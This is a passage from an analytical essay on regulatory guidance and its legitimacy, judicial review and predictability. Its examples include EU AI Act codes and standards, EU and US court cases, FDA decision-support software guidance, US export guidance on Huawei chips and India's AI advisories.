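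The D.C. Circuit was less receptive to this kind of argument in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), a case about EPA guidance on permits for coal mines. It held that the guidance was not binding because applicants could legally ignore it, however much pressure they felt. Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion before joining the Supreme Court, hoped that the law on guidance would reach "a place of clarity and predictability" (quoted in Nabavi Noori, 2022).

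### Do agencies use guidance to avoid procedure?

Guidance would be harder to defend if officials chose it to avoid the procedures for binding rules. American administrative lawyers had long suspected that officials did this, according to a review in Jotwell. Raso was the first to test the suspicion on a large scale.

Raso used two sets of data. One gave the number of guidance documents that the EPA, the FDA, OSHA, the tax authority and the communications regulator each issued per binding rule in each year from 1996 to 2006. The other came from lists of all "significant" guidance in effect, which President George W. Bush required departments to compile under a 2007 executive order. Guidance could be significant because, for instance, it affected the economy by at least $100 million a year.

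| What Raso would expect if agencies used guidance strategically | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| More guidance per rule as a president's time runs out | 11.4 documents per rule in a president's third year, 2.3 in the eighth |
| More guidance when different parties control Congress and the presidency | 9.4 documents per rule against 7.0, a difference that was not statistically significant |
| More guidance from agencies that Congress questions often | A weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.22) |
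| More guidance from agencies that companies sue often | A weak correlation in the opposite direction (−0.24) |
| A new administration revises much of the old guidance | Bush's appointees had modified 103 of 723 significant documents |

Important guidance also looked rare. The 15 departments and agencies in the second data set had 723 significant guidance documents in effect in August 2008, but had issued 9,338 significant rules since 1993, or about 13 rules for each guidance document. Raso concluded that agencies do not often use guidance to make important policy outside notice and comment, and that anyone who wants to restrict guidance should first produce evidence of abuse.

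The data support a weaker conclusion. The comparison of divided and unified government is imprecise, and the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 fewer documents per rule to 14 more. The figures for the seventh and eighth years of a presidency come only from Bill Clinton's. The count of significant guidance includes only documents still in force in 2008, while the count of rules includes all those issued over 15 years.

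The figure on revisions has the same flaw. If Bush's appointees had withdrawn a document, it would not have been on the 2008 list, so the data cannot show how often they repealed their predecessors' guidance. They had also written some of the listed documents. For example, about a third of the Department of Education's guidance implemented a 2002 law. Raso gives the revision rate as 11.8%, but 103 out of 723 is 14%.

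The count of significant guidance excludes the FDA and all independent agencies. It therefore leaves out the Securities and Exchange Commission, which issued the accounting bulletin, and the Federal Reserve, which issued the model-risk letter. The GAO later classified both documents as rules. Raso acknowledges that the FDA and the tax authority use guidance far more than other agencies. More recent events also fit the study poorly, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 documents in one day after a change of president.

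The critics' numbers are weak too. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* reports that federal guidance grew by 46% between autumn 2020 and summer 2022, from more than 73,000 documents to almost 110,000. The foundation campaigns against such guidance, and such totals include many documents that don't add to anyone's duties.

Raso's study mainly provides evidence about what officials intend and how often they use important guidance. It gives some reason to doubt that evasion is routine. But Parrillo found that companies feel bound by guidance even when officials do not mean to bind them, so the complaint about pressure does not depend on officials having bad motives.

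### Who takes part in drafting

Regulators can partly answer the claim that they act without procedures by consulting the public. The Commission consulted on its guidelines for general-purpose models and raised the compute threshold tenfold before publishing the final version. The EDPB first publishes most of its guidelines as drafts for comment. Still, a regulator may ignore comments, and a large company can spend far more time writing them than a charity can.

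The independent experts who drafted the General-Purpose AI Code worked in an unusually open process, but the AI Office also hired outside help. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained to the European Ombudsman about the hiring in June 2025.

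The groups argued that both consultancies had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Microsoft gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might harm their work. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups had already raised the conflict in April.

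These business ties are good evidence of a conflict of interest but do not show that either consultancy changed the text. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* summarises an earlier report in which the groups made the broader claim that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. The Commission denied that companies had better access than others. The outcome does not settle the dispute, because Meta rejected the final Code as too strict while some members of the European Parliament found it too weak.

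Participation matters even more for harmonised standards, because they carry a presumption of conformity. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that such standards are part of EU law, although private bodies write them, and that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail. Yet the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of AI standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. The group complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025.

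In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted a larger role. Seven of its officials are non-voting observers on the committee that drafts the AI standards. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the standards bodies must report every six months on how well they involve small companies and civil society. But the Commission had also told the group that it held no documents showing who employs the committee's experts. It can therefore check whether a draft meets the Act's requirements, but not whether employees of a few large companies wrote most of it.

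In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked to meet Commission staff, partly to find out whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November, in which she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

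The Commission proposed a reform of the standards system in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation. Smaller companies have different interests from large ones, but representing them does not replace representing the people whose rights the AI Act protects.

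### Challenging guidance in EU courts

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets companies and governments ask the EU courts to annul an act. It excludes recommendations and opinions, and covers other acts only if they are meant to have legal effects on third parties. Judges look at an act's content as well as its title. In 1997 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission "communication" on pension funds because it imposed new obligations.

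In 2018, the Court took a narrow view of legal effects in *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P). The Commission had recommended detailed measures to protect people who gamble online, and Belgium objected that the Commission had no power to harmonise national gambling rules. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Belgium was right. It held that the recommendation was not binding, and that the treaties give the Commission a separate power to "exhort and persuade".

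In April 2025 the General Court took the same approach in *Meta v EDPB* (T-319/24), about the EDPB's opinion on "consent or pay" models. Meta pointed to words such as "should" and "in most cases". According to Barczentewicz, the judges read these as calling for in-depth consideration of such models, not condemning them in general, and held that the opinion had no direct legal consequences for Meta. Under this approach, a regulator can usually avoid the risk of annulment by writing "should" instead of "must", even if companies react to both in the same way.

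Companies can also challenge guidance indirectly, through national courts. The French banking federation challenged the European Banking Authority's 2016 guidelines on retail products this way. It asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the French supervisor's announcement that it complied with the guidelines. The Conseil d'État then asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid.

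The Court ruled in *FBF v ACPR* (C-911/19) in July 2021, more than five years after the guidelines were issued. It confirmed that nobody could have challenged them directly, but held that national courts may refer questions about the validity of any EU act, binding or not. It also said that it would review non-binding acts as stringently as binding ones. Such indirect challenges can succeed, since the Court had declared a recommendation by the same authority invalid four months earlier.

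The French banks lost because the Court read the authority's powers broadly. The directives behind the guidelines concern how banks organise and control themselves, not how they design products. The Court's Advocate General, Michal Bobek, thought this clear mismatch made the guidelines invalid. The Court relied instead on a clause that lets the authority act on matters the directives do not directly cover, if this is necessary to apply them consistently. A European financial authority may therefore recommend something the directives do not require, but a bank that departs from the recommendation has not necessarily broken the law.

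A challenger using the indirect route also needs a national measure to attack and a national court that will hear the case. French courts accept challenges to non-binding texts more readily than courts in some other member states. The Commission itself supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, so they may have no national measure to challenge. They would have to wait for a Commission decision against them, such as a fine, and argue before the EU courts that the guideline it relied on misreads the Act.

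In February 2026 the Court of Justice made it easier to challenge the EDPB's binding decisions. *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (Pingen, 2026) explains the case, *WhatsApp v EDPB* (C-97/23 P). Other national authorities had objected to the Irish authority's draft decision on WhatsApp, and the EDPB settled the dispute in 2021. It told the Irish authority to find further breaches, treat certain coded data as personal and raise the fine. The penalties totalled €225 million. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge because it considered the EDPB's decision a preparatory step. The Court of Justice disagreed because the Irish authority had no discretion to depart from that decision, and it sent the case back to the General Court.

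| Act | Can a company challenge it directly in the EU courts? | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB guideline or opinion | No, if it is genuinely non-binding | A national court's question to the Court of Justice |
| EDPB binding decision | Yes, if it directly affects the company | A national case against the authority's final decision |
| Commission guideline on AI models | No, if it is genuinely non-binding | A challenge to a later Commission decision |
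| Commission fine under the AI Act | Yes | None needed |

*WhatsApp* may matter indirectly for guidelines and opinions, although it does not open them to challenge. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, if a national authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, another authority or the Commission can take the matter to the Board for a binding decision. The company concerned could then challenge the Board's reading directly. This only helps if a national authority is willing to disagree with the Board first.

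### Challenging guidance in US courts

American courts are more willing to find that guidance is really a rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that challenges to policy statements often depend on whether the document is in fact a legislative rule. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged EPA guidance on how often factories and power plants must monitor their emissions. The document ended with a notice that it was only guidance. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the notice as boilerplate, found that officials treated the document as binding, and struck it down because the EPA had issued it without public notice and comment.

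An agency can still issue guidance after *Appalachian Power*, but it must leave its staff and companies real freedom to depart from it. Raso notes that challengers often fail before a court considers whether the guidance leaves that freedom, because they must show that the agency's position is final and that the dispute is ready for a court to decide.

*Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) made guidance easier to change. The Department of Labor had told banks in 2006 that mortgage loan officers had no right to overtime pay, and in 2010 it told them the opposite. The D.C. Circuit required notice and comment before an agency reversed an established interpretation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because courts may not add to the procedures Congress prescribed. An agency may therefore reverse its interpretation without notice and comment, as long as the new text only interprets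 existing law.

The other two cases concern how much weight a court gives an agency's reading. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a veteran disputed how the Department of Veterans Affairs read its own regulation on disability benefits. The Supreme Court kept the rule that judges defer to such readings, but only if the regulation is still ambiguous after they have used every ordinary method of interpretation. The reading must also be reasonable, draw on the agency's expertise, and represent its official and considered position, so a staff FAQ would rarely qualify.

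*Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice, begun in 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This affected guidance less than binding rules, because the Court had already held in 2001 that most informal interpretations did not qualify for this deference. Judges are more likely to find a reading persuasive if the agency adopted it soon after the statute was passed and has kept to it. *Perez* lets an agency change its interpretation freely, but after *Loper Bright* each change gives judges a reason to give its reading less weight.

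A company that can get into court now has a better chance of defeating an agency's reading of a statute, but people who want more enforcement do not. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, which makes guidance that narrows a duty very hard to challenge. The legitimacy argument applies to such guidance too, since a regulator has no more right to cancel a duty than to invent one. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws without Parliament's consent.

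### If regulators stayed silent

The best defence of guidance is that regulators would make the same choices without it. The AI Office has to decide which models count as general-purpose before it can ask anyone for documents. If it had published no threshold, its staff would still have used one, and providers would have had to guess it from the cases they heard about. Large companies that employ former officials would have guessed most accurately. Outsiders can compare published guidance with the statute, as critics of the energy-data exception did, which they could not do with an internal practice.

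Raso adds that agency leaders use guidance to direct their staff, and that restricting it could push agencies towards deciding each case separately. Enforcement would then be less consistent, and nobody could comment on it beforehand.

This is a strong reason for regulators to publish their readings, but not to treat a published reading as the only acceptable one or to issue it without consulting anyone. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents draw. Regulators may say how they read the law, but they have no authority to penalise a company merely for departing from that reading, or to excuse a company from a duty the statute clearly imposes.

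### Three procedural remedies

Legislators could require regulators to consult on guidance and to give reasons for each departure from the text. Regulators will seldom admit that they have departed from a statute, so the duty would work better if it required them to list and justify every number, condition and exception that does not appear in the articles. For the rule on modified AI models, the Commission would have to state that the one-third threshold is its own and explain why it suits changes that use little compute but make a model dangerous. The New York City department would have had to notice that its FAQ left out the alternative selection process mentioned in the law.

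The EDPB came close to this in its draft on anonymisation, which acknowledged that its simplified approach can go beyond the legal standard. The added burden would be modest for guidelines, which regulators already consult on, but consulting on every FAQ answer would be impractical. A sensible compromise would be to limit FAQs to what a guideline or the statute already contains.

American experience suggests putting such duties in a statute. President Bush's 2007 order introduced a review of significant guidance, and President Obama revoked it two years later. According to *Backdoor rulemaking*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the first Trump administration ordered agencies to publish their guidance and treat it as non-binding in practice, and the Biden administration revoked those limits. By contrast, Congress wrote requirements for the FDA's guidance into law in 1997, so a new president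 cannot simply cancel them.

Approval by implementing act would suit codes of practice better than it would suit guidelines. If the Commission had approved the General-Purpose AI Code this way before legislators abolished the power, somebody with legal authority would have taken responsibility for the text, and a court could have reviewed the approval as a binding act. The committee of member states would also have had to decide whether to accept the energy-data exception. But approval could not have made an unlawful exception lawful, because an implementing act cannot change the statute it implements.

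Approval has serious drawbacks, though. It would have given the Code "general validity", which companies outside the Code could reasonably have feared. The European Parliament has no veto over implementing acts. A vote at the end also would not correct unequal access during the drafting.

A right to challenge guidance directly would do most to expose guidance that misreads the law. In July 2019 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, stated in guidelines that websites could never make access conditional on accepting cookies. Trade associations challenged the guidelines directly before the Conseil d'État, which ruled in June 2020 that the CNIL could not, in a non-binding text, deduce such a general ban from the requirement of free consent. The CNIL published revised guidelines that autumn. The Dutch guidance on commercial interests, which nobody challenged directly, lasted five years.

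This would be harder to arrange for the EU as a whole. The treaty excludes recommendations and opinions from annulment, so a new regulation cannot simply grant the right to challenge them. The Court could interpret "legal effects" more broadly, as Bobek has urged, but that might hurt some companies. Anyone who clearly could have challenged an EU act directly, but missed the two-month deadline, cannot challenge it later in a national court. Under the broader interpretation, companies would have to sue over every doubtful guideline within two months or risk losing the chance to contest it.

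Finance already has a limited way to challenge guidance. Since the 2019 reform of the European financial authorities, a person directly and individually concerned by a guideline can send the Commission a reasoned opinion that the authority that issued it has exceeded its powers. The Commission is itself a regulator under the AI Act, so a similar procedure there would need a different reviewer.

A right to challenge guidance would also mainly correct guidance that is stricter than the law, because companies have the money and standing to sue, while a job applicant or a patient can rarely show that a guideline affects them directly. Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints and court cases on behalf of people whose data a company has misused. EU legislators could require member states to give similar organisations access to national courts when an authority's guidance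 waives a duty that protects the people they represent.

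## What changing guidance costs in predictability

Even if a company cannot get a court to review a guideline, it can plan around it while the guideline stays the same, because guidance reduces the number of readings of a statute that the company has to prepare for. But the regulator can change its reading without a vote by legislators, and a company that built its products around the old reading then has to pay to redesign them. A guideline can therefore be a good basis for this year's decisions but a poor one for an investment meant to last a decade.

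### When early precision pays

The usual reference on legal precision is a 1992 analysis by Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard. Kaplow defines a rule as a law that settles in advance what people may do, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on excessive speed, leaves a court to decide what was allowed after someone has acted. Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must investigate the question beforehand, but less to use, because each person doesn't need advice on what a court would decide. A rule is therefore cheaper overall if the same question comes up often enough.

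Suppose a precise answer costs a regulator €2 million to work out and saves each company €50,000 in legal advice. The answer pays for itself if it helps more than 40 companies. Because a court may reject guidance, it saves companies less than a binding rule would. If they still buy half the advice, the answer has to help more than 80 companies.

The European Commission's compute threshold for general-purpose models probably passes this test, since hundreds of models are near or above it. A question that concerns two or three developers is cheaper to settle by letter. Precise early guidance is most valuable when companies are about to make investments they cannot easily undo, but the regulator must already know enough to choose an answer it can keep. If it sets a number too early, companies save legal fees for a year or two and then have to start again.

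### A 20 percent chance of reversal

If a guideline has a 20% chance of being reversed each year, the chance that it changes within five years is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

Suppose a company can meet the guideline in two ways. Staff can check its software's output by hand for €1 million a year, or engineers can redesign the software once for €4 million. The company plans five years ahead, and both measures become useless if the regulator drops the guideline. If the guideline were certain to last, checking by hand would cost €5 million, so the company would choose the redesign. With a 20% yearly chance of reversal, it will probably not have to pay for all five years. The expected cost of checking by hand, in millions of euros, is:

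1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 ≈ 3.4

| Yearly chance of reversal | Chance of a change within five years | Expected cost of checking by hand (€ million) | Cost of the redesign (€ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Redesign |
| 10% | 41% | 4.1 | 4.0 | Redesign, narrowly |
| 20% | 67% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Checking by hand |
| 40% | 92% | 2.3 | 4.0 | Checking by hand |

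The company switches to the temporary fix once the yearly chance of reversal exceeds about 11%. It still complies, but the people the statute protects may have to rely on tired staff checking outputs instead of safer software.

The example assumes that a reversal makes the redesign worthless. If the redesigned software would satisfy every plausible reading of the statute, it protects the company whichever reading prevails, so uncertainty makes the redesign more attractive.

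Nobody knows how often regulators reverse technology guidance. Raso's count of revised American guidance implies a rate of roughly 2% a year, which is probably too low because the count omits withdrawn documents. Reversals also cluster, as when US financial agencies withdrew guidance after the 2024 election, so a company should expect more of them after a change of government than in an average year.

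### Medical software under unchanged words

In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps doctors make decisions from the definition of a medical device. The exclusion matters because a device may need clearance from the FDA before anyone can sell it. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
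3. It is meant for "supporting or providing recommendations" to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them.

The FDA published draft guidance on these conditions in 2017, a revised draft in 2019, and a final version on 28 September 2022. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the FDA interpreted the exclusion much more narrowly in the final version than in the 2019 draft, so software that would have qualified under the draft no longer did.

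The third condition caused the most trouble. In the presentation *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA officials Fulmer and Paulsen explained that software could give a doctor a list of options but not a specific treatment plan for a patient. The FDA also treated software that calculated a patient's risk of a disease as a device. A program that recommended the one suitable antibiotic was a device, though one that listed three might not be. Frier Levitt, a law firm, notes that critics accused the FDA of making developers build artificial choices into their tools.

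The FDA probably widened the law with its list requirement. The plural "recommendations" gives the requirement some support, but a general federal statute on interpretation provides that plural words normally include the singular, and nothing in the third condition requires several options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics who thought the 2022 conditions had no statutory basis included the chairman of the Senate's health committee.

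On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued a more relaxed version, which it replaced on 29 January. Congress had not changed the four conditions. In the current text, the FDA (2026) still considers software with a single specific output to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still regulate the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

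Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unclear why the FDA promised not to enforce the law instead of changing its reading of the third condition. They consider the outcome the same for developers but point out that the FDA can withdraw the promise. This matters to a company deciding whether to invest. If the FDA had accepted single recommendations as meeting the third condition, it would not consider the software a device. Under the current text, the company is selling a device against which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the law. It is also unclear from the example of heart problems whether software that predicts the risk for the next month needs clearance.

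The FDA issued the January guidance without first asking for public comments. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes of this size. The 1997 statute on FDA guidance requires public participation before the agency makes more than minor changes to an interpretation, unless it decides participation is not feasible or appropriate. Companies may welcome a quick relaxation, but the FDA could use the same exception to tighten its reading just as quickly.

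### Huawei's chips and an unenforced export rule

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published guidance on AI chips designed in China. Its press release said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS changed the release within days to mention only "the risks of using" such chips, The Japan Times reported. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the new version on 16 May. The reworded release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May and does not mention the change.

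The guidance was worded more cautiously than the first press release. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) says that using the chips "risks violating" export controls. AP's *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025) reported on this guidance on 15 May, before Akin Gump noted the new release. A company that read only the press release would have seen a worldwide ban where the guidance set out a strong presumption.

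General Prohibition 10 is a binding regulation. It forbids anyone to use, sell, finance or service an item covered by US export controls if they know that someone has violated those controls in connection with that item. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. BIS reasoned that Chinese designers had probably made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licences. Announcing this also made it hard for anyone to claim ignorance. BIS named three Ascend models and advised companies to ask their suppliers for proof of authorisation.

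This is a plausible way to apply the regulation, and the BIS had used it in 2022 for aircraft flown into Russia. The first press release went further than the regulation because it made no exception for licensed chips. The BIS changed the release but still warned companies "in the United States and abroad" about fines and imprisonment.

The BIS later made a less visible change in meetings with industry groups. According to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), officials told companies that most activities connected with such a chip would raise a problem. A company could be liable for supplying a part that someone else puts into a server containing the chip, or for updating software that supports it. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, finds the legal basis unclear because the supplier does not use or service the chip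 itself. He asks the BIS to publish its interpretation and reasons. Unless it does, companies that were not at the meetings would have to learn of the broader reading from their lawyers.

In the same press release, the BIS also announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, two days after the announcement, so those that had prepared for the deadline had spent money on a rule that would not be enforced. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the BIS had still not issued a replacement. It also reported that the GAO had classified the non-enforcement policy as a "rule" in May 2026, which meant that the policy could not formally take effect until the BIS sent it to Congress.

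The scope of the promise was also uncertain. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, the BIS clarified that the pause did not cover an older licence requirement, dating from 2023, for chips sent to foreign branches of Chinese companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*. An exporter that had read the announcement too broadly might by then have been breaking the law for a year.

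### India's two-week permission requirement

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology advised online platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reports that platforms also had until 16 March to describe what they had done to comply. Three days after the advisory, a junior minister posted on social media that the permission requirement did not apply to start-ups, although the advisory contained no such exception.

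On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped both the permission requirement and the report. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry's concerns were the reason. The ministry had based the earlier advisory on the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which require platforms to exercise due diligence over what users post. That advisory clearly widened the rules, because a duty to check content does not naturally include a duty to get permission before launching a model.

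In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) takes the withdrawal as evidence that India's approach is agile. A quick correction is better than a slow one, but the ministry could have heard the same objections by publishing a draft, and then no developer would have had to decide whether to postpone a launch.

Companies could wait because the advisory was not binding. In March 2026 the ministry proposed to change that for future advisories. Its draft Rule 3(4) would require platforms to follow its clarifications, advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence. A platform that fails to exercise due diligence can lose its "safe harbour", the protection from liability for what its users post. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*, no earlier rule tied that protection to advisories, and platforms could contest them or delay acting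 on them without consequence.

The ministry's notice, which TaxGuru reproduces, describes the draft amendments as "clarificatory and procedural in nature". That is hard to accept, since the draft would attach a serious penalty to texts that previously had none. The draft would also limit the ministry, which, according to Mondaq's *India's Evolving Intermediary Framework*, would have to issue each instruction in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and keep it consistent with the underlying Act. A court might well have rejected the 2024 permission requirement as inconsistent with the Act, but a platform that waited for a ruling before complying would have risked its safe harbour.

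Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises the draft rules because platforms would have to obey a range of documents issued by the executive, rather than only court orders or government notifications as before. The ministry can already change its binding rules quickly. In February 2026, it cut the deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three. The draft's Rule 3(4) would let it add duties without amending the rules.

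The rule was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the other amendments. The ministry has continued to issue advisories, some of which protect users. In December it told platforms to share government takedown notices with the people affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

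### Who pays for the changes

New guidelines burden small companies more in proportion to their size, because reading one takes about as much work for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. Small companies may also be more cautious. Gonzalez and Newberger describe some that asked the FDA about wellness products like those large technology companies were already selling. The FDA told them that their products were medical devices, then relaxed that policy on the same day it issued the guidance on software for doctors. The companies that asked had therefore lost time to competitors that had not. This is a law firm's account of its own experience, so it cannot show how often this happened.

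In a 2017 article on high-risk medical devices in the United States, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than later ones. Approval times fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that type, whereas technical novelty made little difference. Small companies were less likely to be first. The study is good evidence that guidance saves companies time while it is in place, but it does not measure what they lose when the FDA changes that guidance.

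Evidence on reversals is more indirect. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion found in 2016 that American companies invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertain economic policy. The effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to undo, as we would expect from the redesign example. But the newspaper index they used covers taxes, budgets and much else, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing a guideline.

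For companies that operate in several countries, conflicting rules can be a worse problem than repeated expense. About a week after the BIS published its guidance on Huawei's chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might violate Chinese law. A data centre company with customers in both countries could not satisfy both governments by choosing the stricter reading. The conflict is milder for medical software. A company that also sells in Europe must still meet EU device law, so the FDA's relaxed guidance saves it less than it saves a competitor that sells only in the United States.

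Relaxing guidance too far can harm patients. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally represent companies, welcome much of the FDA's change but warn of possible harm from unvalidated risk scores. A doctor who sees such a score may not know whether the FDA reviewed the software, left it alone under the January policy or was unaware of it. Relaxing guidance can also help patients, because useful software reaches hospitals sooner. No one has reliably measured either effect yet.

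### When uncertainty helps regulators learn

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that legal uncertainty is necessary "within reasonable bounds" because it lets regulators and companies work out together what an abstract requirement means. If the Commission specified every detail of the AI Act now, it would have to guess what counts as adequate human oversight of systems that hardly anyone has tested.

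The main example Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give is a small company that tests recruitment software in a regulatory sandbox. The company proposes ways to measure fairness or robustness, the supervising authority responds, and the two revise the tests until they agree on what the law requires of this product. They then write a joint exit report that other companies and authorities can use. Legislators and standards bodies can learn from many such reports which requirements work. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim.

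The argument is sound within limits, but it rests on theory and earlier workshops, and no measurement shows that uncertainty produced better rules. In one workshop on human oversight, participants found the vague wording problematic but also valued the flexibility. People can learn from uncertainty only if someone records what companies tried and what happened. The regulator must also publish the lessons, or each company will have to learn them separately. Finally, mistakes must be small enough to correct, which is more plausible for mistakes in the format of a company's documentation than for mistakes in software that advises on heart disease.

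Sandboxes meet these conditions better than sudden changes of guidance. The BIS gave no explanation when it reworded its press release, and companies learned only that the agency might change its mind again. The FDA received 67 comments on its 2019 draft and dropped parts of it in response to experience or legal doubts, but it made the 2026 changes without public consultation. Regulators can have good reasons to leave a question open, but those reasons do not justify giving a firm answer and then changing it without saying what they learned.

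Companies will not experiment if an honest mistake could ruin them, so Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects participants in a regulatory sandbox from administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for damage to others. Companies outside a sandbox have no equivalent general protection.

### Companies that relied on guidance

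EU law protects legitimate expectations, but much less when they rest on guidance that misread the law. In *Agroferm* (2013), a Danish dispute about sugar subsidies, the Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a legitimate expectation against an unambiguous provision of EU law, and that a national authority cannot create one by applying EU law wrongly.

The Court was similarly strict about fines in *Schenker* (2013). Austrian freight companies had agreed on prices after their lawyers advised them that this was lawful and an Austrian court approved the arrangement under national law. The Court held that a company cannot escape a fine for breaking EU competition law by showing that it relied on a lawyer's advice or a national competition authority's decision. A regulator may still reduce the fine if the company acted in good faith. The Commission would also find it hard to justify a large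 fine against a company that had followed the Commission's own guideline.

Organisations that follow a mistaken guideline also risk private claims. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can seek compensation from an organisation that misused their data, unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way for the event that caused the damage. An organisation that chose to follow the guideline would struggle to prove that.

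Companies that followed guidance stricter than the statute complied with the law, so they need no protection from fines, but they rarely recover what they spent. To win damages from an EU institution or a member state, they would have to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them. An authority's misreading of an unclear provision seldom counts as such a breach. Dutch companies that gave up lawful uses of data between 2019 and 2024 would therefore find it hard to win damages.

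American courts also generally refuse to hold the government to its officials' mistakes. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following a federal office's outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Supreme Court held that mistaken advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.

Companies have more protection when an agency's new reading would penalize past conduct. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new Labor Department reading that would have exposed drug companies to large overtime claims for a period in which the department had never objected to their practice. The Court called this "unfair surprise". But an agency may still apply a new reading from now on, and vague guidance gives companies little protection. In 2025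 the Court rejected e-cigarette makers' complaint that the FDA had unlawfully departed from its guidance on what studies they needed, partly because the agency had committed itself to so little.

The strongest American protection comes from particular statutes. Employers have a defence against federal wage claims if they relied in good faith on a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's wage division, even if the department later withdrew it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act similarly protects lenders that followed an official interpretation that a court later rejects. In *Perez*, the case about mortgage loan officers' overtime, the Supreme Court cited the wage defence as one of the ways Congress already protects employers when agencies change their interpretations. Each defence covers only the kinds of text its statute names, so a staff FAQ will usually not qualify.

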